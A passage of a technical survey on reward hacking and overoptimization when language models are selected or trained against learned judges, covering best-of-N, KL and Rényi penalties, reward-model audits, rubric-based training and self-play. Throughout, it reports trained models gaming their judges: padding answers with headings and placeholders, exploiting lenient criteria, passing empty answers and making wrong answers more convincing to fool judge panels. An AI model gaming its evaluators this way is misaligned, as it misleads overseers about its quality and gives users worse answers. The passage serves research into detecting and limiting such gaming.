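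These results limit the score but do not guarantee quality, as best-of-N shows most clearly. Best-of-N can make no output more than N times as likely, and the paper concludes that it therefore avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But against the judge with Student-t noise, best-of-N loses most of its gains in quality by N = 1,000, even though its scores grow slowly.

Common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang, Li and colleagues added heavy tails for their main experiment. They trained a player with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. The 6th power turns a score of 3 into 729, for example, but the ranking of outputs stays the same. A stronger reward model supplied the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the player drifted,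 whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the heavy tails came from the player exploiting the reward model.

The comparison used β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also penalized the same drift more heavily. Some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

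*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a penalty on the size of the training gradient as an alternative to a KL penalty. With ordinary reward models, the gradient penalty generally did better, and by a larger margin when the reward model was weaker. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference point did slightly better.

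### Bounding the score

A simpler defence against the failure in Theorem 1 is to clip the score. If scores are capped at 10, the player that produces outputs with unclipped scores above 1,000 with probability 1% gains less than 0.1 on average, instead of 15. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded or light-tailed score prevents catastrophic Goodhart of this kind.

The limit has to apply to each output's score. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average score and subtract the KL divergence, they make the problem worse. A player can then get nearly the full value of the score from a few extreme outputs and keep its penalty low by leaving its other outputs unchanged.

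Clipping also has a drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose developers clip the reward for each trade at ±10. An agent that gains 10 on each of 99 trades and loses 10,000 on the next receives a total reward of 980, but its owner has lost 9,010. This matters less for most text, because one answer is seldom worth thousands of times as much as another.

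Many learned judges, including Wang's, already give bounded scores. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them, but players still learned to fool Wang's.

### Selecting cautiously

In best-of-N, drawing more outputs always means selecting more aggressively. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a pessimistic selection rule:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(U − τ, 0) over the batch equals β.
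3. Go through a batch of outputs in order, accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds τ, and return the first one accepted.

This approximates the best player under an order-2 penalty of strength β. Once N is large enough, further draws hardly change the result. In the example with three outputs, β = 0.05 gives the overrated output C a probability of 5%, and average quality stays at 0.88 however many outputs the developer draws, compared with 0.54 for best-of-64. Quality still depends on β, and is only 0.69 at β = 0.001. A well-chosen KL penalty does almost as well, reaching 0.86 at β = 0.04.

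Up to constants, the paper guarantees that the rule falls short of a better target player by at most ε√C + βC + ε²/β, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error and C is again coverage. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β makes this bound about 0.09, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N at its best N. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't. But a poor choice of β doesn't become more harmful as N grows, because the guarantee doesn't depend on N.

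The measured gains were mostly modest. When Phi-3-Mini, a small model, answered school mathematics problems and the weakest of four reward models scored the answers, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer. Pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimistic selection gained 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimistic selection, because it used its best β while best-of-N used an untuned N.

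### Finding the right N

A developer who can measure the quality of some outputs can look for the best N directly. Average quality under best-of-N depends only on the quality-by-rank curve Q(u), which gives the average quality of outputs at rank u of the judge's scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, introduce HedgeTune, which estimates this curve from labelled outputs and solves for the N at which more search stops helping:

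∫ Q(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the example with three outputs, the solution is 4.4, which rounds to N = 4, where quality peaks. HedgeTune can also tune softer rules, such as soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-N picks among the N outputs at random but favours higher scores by an adjustable amount. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training, and its results are almost identical to those of the optimal player under a KL penalty.

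HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, average quality has at most one peak or trough as N changes. This theorem is too strong. Suppose outputs in the lower half of the scores are bad and those in the upper half are good, except that the top 1% are bad apart from the top 0.01%, which are good. Best-of-N then returns a good output 93% of the time at N = 6, about 5% at N = 460, and 99% at N = 50,000. The equation HedgeTune solves has a solution near the trough as well as near the peak. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, in which quality under best-of-N has no more turning points than Q(u) has. HedgeTune is therefore reliable when the curve has a single peak.

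In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues used a judge that was perfect except among its top 5% of scores, where it ranked answers in reverse. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best setting gave roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences. Where quality rose and then fell, the tuned methods reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the judge was wrong throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

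### Judging the danger from scores alone

Labels are expensive, so Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to decide how cautious to be on each prompt from the scores alone. Their method interpolates between soft best-of-N, which weights outputs exponentially by score, and pessimistic selection, which weights them linearly. It becomes more cautious when the scores have what the authors call a heavy tail.

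Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many outputs score close to 1. In their model, the share of outputs within a distance d of the maximum is d^(1/κ). With κ = 5, 40% of outputs score above 0.99, and the method selects cautiously. With κ = 0.2, only one in ten billion does, and the method selects aggressively. Both distributions are bounded, so they are light-tailed in the usual sense, and neither describes the judge's errors. If a prompt is easy and most answers deserve their high scores, κ is large even though the judge has made no mistake.

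The experiments covered three question-answering benchmarks and one set of open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024. In the plotted results, the method reached higher quality than pessimistic selection and avoided the later decline of best-of-N. The authors warn that the estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50, and that the formula for turning κ into a degree of caution is a heuristic.

Gui and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that scores alone are enough to identify cases where a lower N would help. A measure of how widely the top scores spread predicted these cases worse than chance (0.36, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a measure based on labelled quality reached 0.98. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because their data lacked the information needed to rescale the scores.

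### A cap that applies only where selection fails

Their own remedy is to lower N only for judges that fail a test. They tried 13 reward models on each of five tasks, or 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each prompt. For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves. If the four highest-scoring answers in one half were worse on average than the full set of 32, they used that half to choose a cap on N and measured its effect on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32.

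In six combinations, all in code generation, the answers the judge scored highest were worse than average. On these six, the caps raised the share of correct answers by 0.092 compared with best-of-32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.0085 (95% interval 0.0019 to 0.0168). Almost all of that came from the six, so the caps made practically no difference elsewhere. A rank-based form of soft best-of-N gained nearly as much, 0.092 on the six and 0.0068 overall, so the main advantage of the cap is that it shows which judges need one.

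A judge that passes the test at N = 32 could still fail at N = 1,000. The cap also depends on the player, so a developer who switches players has to repeat the measurement. Measuring is easy for code that comes with tests. But for essays and advice, where developers most need a learned judge, people or a more reliable judge would have to supply the labels.

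## Tails and overoptimization measured in real judges

The safeguard a developer needs depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. If the errors are heavy-tailed but independent of quality, search at worst does no better than a random draw. If the judge overrates bad outputs the most, search can do worse than a random draw. The judges that researchers have measured mostly have light-tailed errors, yet optimizing against similar judges often lowers quality.

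### The tails of judges' scores

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They had the models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The small model's scores for random tokens were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and one outlier suggested a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest values lie above the logarithm of a cut-off. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^k, the estimate settles near 1/k. For Starling's largest scores it was about 0.20,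 which would mean k = 5. A tail like that would matter in practice, because quality had declined by N = 512 in the simulations by Gui and colleagues with both 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. But the estimate fluctuated as the cut-off moved, and Kwa and colleagues considered it consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the result for Llama's texts, since no realistic player writes random tokens.

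Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also reports an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's outputs. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by only 0.02. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million draws and would raise the average score far more. The search therefore found nothing close to the extreme scores at low KL divergence that make a KL penalty fail, although it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

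*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) provides similar evidence for a newer judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored a one-billion-parameter model's work on competition mathematics problems. In nine sets of scores, a normal curve closely fitted the top 20%, even though the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. A model that small probably solves very few of these problems, so most of the scores would belong to wrong answers and directly reflect the judge's error. But the top 20% is a broad definition of a tail, since best-of-1,000 selects mostly from the top 0.1%.

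Estimates of tails are also imprecise. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error for one common method, which fits a curve to the values above a threshold and estimates a shape parameter. The parameter is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/k for a power law with tail exponent k. With 160 values above the threshold (the top 1% of 16,000 samples), the standard error is about 0.08 when the true shape is 0. At that precision, a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (shape 0.33) would be distinguishable from an exponential tail, but one with 10 degrees of freedom (shape 0.1) would not.

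The choice of threshold also affects the estimate. Hsu and colleagues explain that a Hill estimate based on only a few top values is noisy, while using many brings in ordinary values that don't follow the tail's pattern. The estimator also requires an unbounded quantity, so for a score U between 0 and 1 they apply it to 1/(1 − U), which grows large as U approaches 1.

Together, these measurements make very heavy tails unlikely for the judges tested, but they can't rule out mildly heavy tails or a very small share of extreme errors.

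### Why a score's tail is indirect evidence

The theorems are about the error X, but these studies measured the score U = V + X. When the quality V is bounded, we can still use the scores to draw conclusions about large positive errors. For example, if V lies between 0 and 1, the error is never larger than the score, so large positive errors must be at least as rare as large scores.

When quality is unbounded, a heavy tail in quality can cancel a heavy tail in error. Suppose a few outputs have a quality of −1,000 and an error of +1,000. They score 0, so the distribution of scores looks ordinary. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unusual. It would do little harm, because outputs that score 0 aren't selected.

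A more serious limitation is that the distribution of scores doesn't show which outputs are good. The judge with normal noise of 1 on good outputs and 2 on bad ones has light-tailed scores, but it gives its highest scores almost entirely to bad outputs. To tell whether a real judge does this, researchers need to know the quality of the outputs it ranks highest.

### An audit of 13 reward models

Gui and colleagues had this information for the 13 reward models they used to test their caps on N, because the answers could be checked. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, instruction following, and short Python programs. Each task had about 500 prompts, and four models released in 2024 generated the answers.

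In 59 of the 65 combinations of judge and task, the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the Python task, where the top four answers were worse than average for nearly half of the judges.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N, up to 32 | Correct programs lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
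| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |

Kwa and colleagues had found that Starling-7B's scores for Llama's texts were roughly normal. On the Python task, the program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. The two studies used different texts, so its scores for programs might have a different tail, but its ranking accuracy of 39% is enough to explain the failure without a heavy tail. Nemotron-340B also failed, although it was by far the largest of the 13 judges.

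Most of these failures don't follow the pattern the argument predicts, in which the judge is useful at first and fails under strong optimization. Four of the six judges ranked a wrong program above a correct one more often than not, so for them even best-of-2 was worse than a random pick. A developer who ran any test on this task would have noticed. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, and it peaked at just N = 2.

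Whether a judge helps or hurts can depend on which model wrote the outputs. Eurus's top four programs were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five judges in the table also helped with some models and hurt with others.

The wrong programs that these judges ranked highly looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to run without a syntax error and to include a description of the function, and more often accompanied by explanatory text. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the high rankings.

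The measured quality of the top-ranked answers was a far better predictor of where limiting N would help than the spread of the highest scores, with an AUC of 0.983 against 0.355. The AUC is the chance that a measure assigns a higher risk to a random case where a limit helps than to a random case where it doesn't. Plain ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference is well within the margin of error. All three figures are uncertain because a limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases.

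The success of plain ranking accuracy is somewhat reassuring. In the simulations, a judge could rank 83% of pairs correctly and still fail badly by N = 512. The audit found no real judge like that, although it only went up to N = 32.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems, and four newer reward models scored them. When the judges saw the question as usual, accuracy never clearly declined for any of them, up to N = 256. The researchers then showed each judge only the answer, formatted as if a user had written it. With one judge, Tulu 3 8B, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256.

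When the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the usual format, Tulu's loss shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The unfamiliar format, and not just the missing question, therefore probably contributed to the original loss. This fits premise 2, although here the researchers changed the judge's input, whereas in the argument optimization changes it.

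### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

The standard measurements of overoptimization date from 2022. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the judges had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the player had 1.2 billion. Quality first rose and then fell, and a simple formula described the curve for each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality over the starting model was:

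- for best-of-N, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how efficiently optimization improves quality at first, and β measures how much this improvement weakens as the player moves away from its starting point. If β were 0, quality would keep rising in a straight line.

For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain returns to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so in practice best-of-N could pass its peak but would hardly ever lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance.

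The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger judges were harder to exploit. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every judge, and β fell smoothly as the judge grew. A larger judge therefore allowed more optimization before the peak and a higher peak, and exploitation did not suddenly stop at any size tested.

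More training data also helped judges of every size once they had about 2,000 comparisons, and larger judges generally improved faster. With less data than that, they all did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the highest gain in quality with a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In that formula, each eightfold increase in data adds a little less than the one before. Going from 600 to 4,800 comparisons adds 0.38b, and going from 38,400 to 307,200 adds 0.31b.

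Gao and colleagues also tested KL penalties. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the judge's score but did not measurably improve quality, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The judge's score rose roughly in a straight line with d, at first faster than quality did, and they attribute this difference in slope to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise that is independent of quality cannot make quality fall.

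Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, training a new judge on fresh data for each stage, and the coefficients stay the same. The total gain from reinforcement learning becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining adds βd log k, which compensates for the extremal part of the loss but leaves the regressional part unchanged. The formula can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit.

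### Overoptimization against rubrics

Recent experiments find the same rise and fall when a language model grading answers against a rubric replaces the reward model. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base using rubrics for general, medical and financial questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini applied them during training. GPT-4.1 also judged the results by comparing Qwen's answers with a stronger model's. With the initial rubrics, Qwen's win rate on medical and financial questions peaked early and then fell rapidly. The decline came much later when the researchers refined the rubrics by comparing several excellent and varied answers.

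They also measured how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The initial rubrics agreed 66.2% of the time for pairs of weak answers but only 40.3% for pairs of strong ones, which refinement raised to between 42% and 49%. This gap looks like an example of premise 2, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Two strong answers probably differ less in quality than two weak ones, and they may often satisfy the same criteria and receive the same score. The researchers counted such ties as errors, so 40.3% agreement doesn't mean that the rubrics usually scored the worse answer higher.

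In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points.

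The loss was larger in a second run on science questions. The stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Smaller players also declined, though the size of the loss did not follow the size of the player:

| Player | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
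| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have risen along with the training judge's. The training judge also erred almost entirely toward leniency. Criteria that it rejected but the stronger judge accepted made up at most 3.1% of the total, so nearly all of the gap came from criteria that only the training judge accepted.

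Late in training, the answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A tidy layout satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer says. To weaken such shortcuts, a random part of each rubric was left out at every training step. With about half the criteria left out, the largest player's late science score rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, and its medical score from 28.2% to 30.1%. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline. Each setting was run only once.

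### Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. Both count as error in U = V + X, but a better judge fixes only misapplied criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results.

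To detect misapplied criteria, they measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had started to accept since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On the starting model's medical answers, the weak judge had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all criteria. That figure has a different denominator from the others, but the contrast illustrates how a test on ordinary outputs can understate the errors that emerge in training.

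With the stronger judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On HealthBench, the player trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the player trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them.

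The medical run with the stronger judge still had a different problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained player's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without one. On a seven-point scale, training lowered overall quality by 1.02 points. Completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

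The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an optimizer sacrifices whatever the objective leaves out. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric. They also used language models to judge overall quality, and people might value completeness more than these models do.

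### Light tails and falling quality

Kwa and colleagues proved that optimization keeps improving quality if the judge's error has a light enough tail and is independent of quality. They then found light tails in real judges, but Gao and colleagues had already measured quality falling under optimization. So at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for some judges.

One possible explanation is that the private reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones. Another is that the open models have heavy tails too, but the search was too weak to find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality, because the features that raise a score undeservedly may also make an output worse.

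Later evidence favours the view that judges' errors depend on the outputs' true quality. Six judges in the code audit selected outputs that were worse than a random draw, which independent errors can't cause, however heavy their tails. The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues also ended below its starting point, according to the judges without a rubric. This is weaker evidence because training can damage a player for reasons unrelated to the judge's errors, whereas best-of-N leaves the player unchanged.

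The rubric runs are also hard to explain by heavy tails because rubric scores lie between 0 and 1, so no single answer can dominate the average. The player instead gained undeserved credit on many answers by repeating the same shortcuts. Such shortcuts don't always lower quality, and a few unnecessary headings are harmless. But once answers reach a length limit, every line of template replaces useful content, and the judge's error grows as quality falls.

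Dependence can also explain why some judges fail immediately and others only later. Starling ranked most wrong programs above correct ones, so any amount of search was harmful. The rubric judges were right often enough to improve the player at first, and their exploitable errors became dominant only as training continued.

The most direct test compares the scores of correct and wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) did this with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and player. Correct answers had higher average scores, but for most judges the scores of wrong answers varied more. This unequal noise can give wrong answers the highest scores even when every tail is light.

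A larger variance doesn't prove that this happens, though. Some wrong answers are obvious nonsense, and if a judge gives those very low scores, the variance grows without any wrong answer reaching the top. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the mathematics experiment by Gui and colleagues, accuracy never clearly declined up to N = 256 when the question was in its usual place.

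## Wrong answers that look ordinary: self-play against a judge without reference answers

Under premises 1 and 2, a judge's exploitable mistakes occur on kinds of output that were rare before optimization. However, a judge can also accept the kinds of wrong answers that the player often writes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a judge that made many such mistakes. The judge saw each problem and a proposed answer, but no reference answer.

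### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou used self-play, in which one model is both player and judge. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. The procedure paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem.
4. Training made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

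A script checked the final answers against a hidden answer key, but only to audit the process. Neither the judge nor the training procedure had access to the key.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The main player, Qwen3-4B, had to answer in a fixed format with its thinking mode off, and it solved only 21% of the test problems. Models of this family solved 76% to 88% when they could reason at length.

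Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed close to 0.20. Because the model grades itself, it might only have become more lenient, so Zhou also had the untrained model judge the trained model's answers. On a subset of 128 problems, the untrained model accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65% before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

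In a control experiment, Zhou trained the model on true correctness instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. With the judge's verdicts, the same training method raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat, so the method alone doesn't explain the inflated pass rate.

Exploitation appeared in only some runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both player and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

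### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou then had other models judge the answers from one of the Qwen3-4B runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the player itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

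The unanimous panel in the last row was hardly stricter than Llama alone. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers instead of 55%. This was the panel's best result in three runs, over which it accepted 65% on average. Llama is less robust than the table suggests, because it also began to reject more correct answers. Before self-play, it accepted correct answers 27 points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards only 8 points more often.

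Training the player on the panel's verdicts raised the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The rate for a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

According to Zhou, this happens because all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Self-play makes wrong answers more plausible, so the panel also accepts them more often. The proof assumes that the judges all respond to a single shared signal, which is only partly true of real judges. Wang found that wrong answers from training against a weak Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, and that those from training against stronger Qwen judges fooled it only sometimes.

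*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to consider judges from other families. It tested 37 models and found that filtering answers helped most when the judge came from a different family than the player, and least when a model checked itself. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. But the players in these tests had not been trained against the judges. Differences between families may also shrink, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

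### Why an accurate player has less room

Let a be the player's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate p counts accepted correct answers and accepted wrong ones:

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The inequality holds because f is at most 1 and m is at least 0. If we score acceptance and correctness as 1, and rejection and incorrectness as 0, this gap is the judge's average error X. In every 100 answers, a player that is right 20% of the time gives 80 wrong ones that the judge might accept, while a player that is right 95% of the time gives five.

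| Player and task | Limit from starting accuracy | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The bound only restates that a pass rate cannot exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The claim that accuracy before training sets the limit can be falsified, because it assumes that training leaves accuracy unchanged. In one of Wang's settings, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The gap reached 0.98, above the 0.67 that the starting accuracy would have allowed.

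The bound is also a poor measure of how easy the judge is to fool. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the player's wrong answers after self-play, and the gap was small mainly because the player gave few wrong answers.

Even so, the bound is a problem for premise 4, which holds that more capable players exploit the judge more. On a fixed task, a more capable player makes fewer mistakes, so the largest possible gap shrinks. The room for exploitation grows again if developers move the player to harder tasks, where it is often wrong.

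A more accurate player can also have less to gain from exploiting the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained players against judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the player exploited the judge on the hard problems alone in seven pairs, and never on the easy ones. Their algorithm, like Wang's, compares answers to the same problem. On an easy problem, most of the player's answers are correct and score well, so an empty answer that the judge accepts gains little. On a hard problem, it scores higher than most of the other answers, and training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly.

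### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to work out the answer itself and to reject the player's answer if uncertain. Under a stricter procedure, the judge had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and could accept the player's answer only if the two matched. This cut false positives to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the player's answer throughout.

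Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If the judge works independently, it can't do this more often than it gets problems wrong. It solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%, and the actual rate should be lower because two wrong answers often differ. The 71.9% from the first instruction is about ten times this limit, which implies that the player's answer had influenced the judge's own working.

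The 1.2% figure comes from fewer than 100 wrong answers, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the player's answers, matching gave false-positive rates of 1.0% and 1.2%. In three runs that used matching as the training signal, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the player's accuracy did not improve.

These results come from a favourable setting, in which the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the player could solve only about 20%. Extra reasoning may also explain part of the benefit, because in the runs with Gemma as the player, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

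A judge that can't solve the task gains nothing by first committing to its own solution. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between how often the judge accepted its pick and how often the pick passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

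*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same pattern with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search repeatedly kept the programs that scored best on visible tests and with the judge. In two runs on a task about merging intervals, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced both numbers to zero. On a task about parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and committing first raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task more reliably than Opus, and with Haiku as the judge under the ordinary procedure, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The outcome depends on whether the judge can do the particular task, which a developer can test beforehand with little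 effort.

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the player. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. A judge that only checks whether the player's answer matches its own would accept all of these shared mistakes. It would also reject every correct answer that it couldn't find itself, so it is a poor supervisor for a player that has surpassed it.

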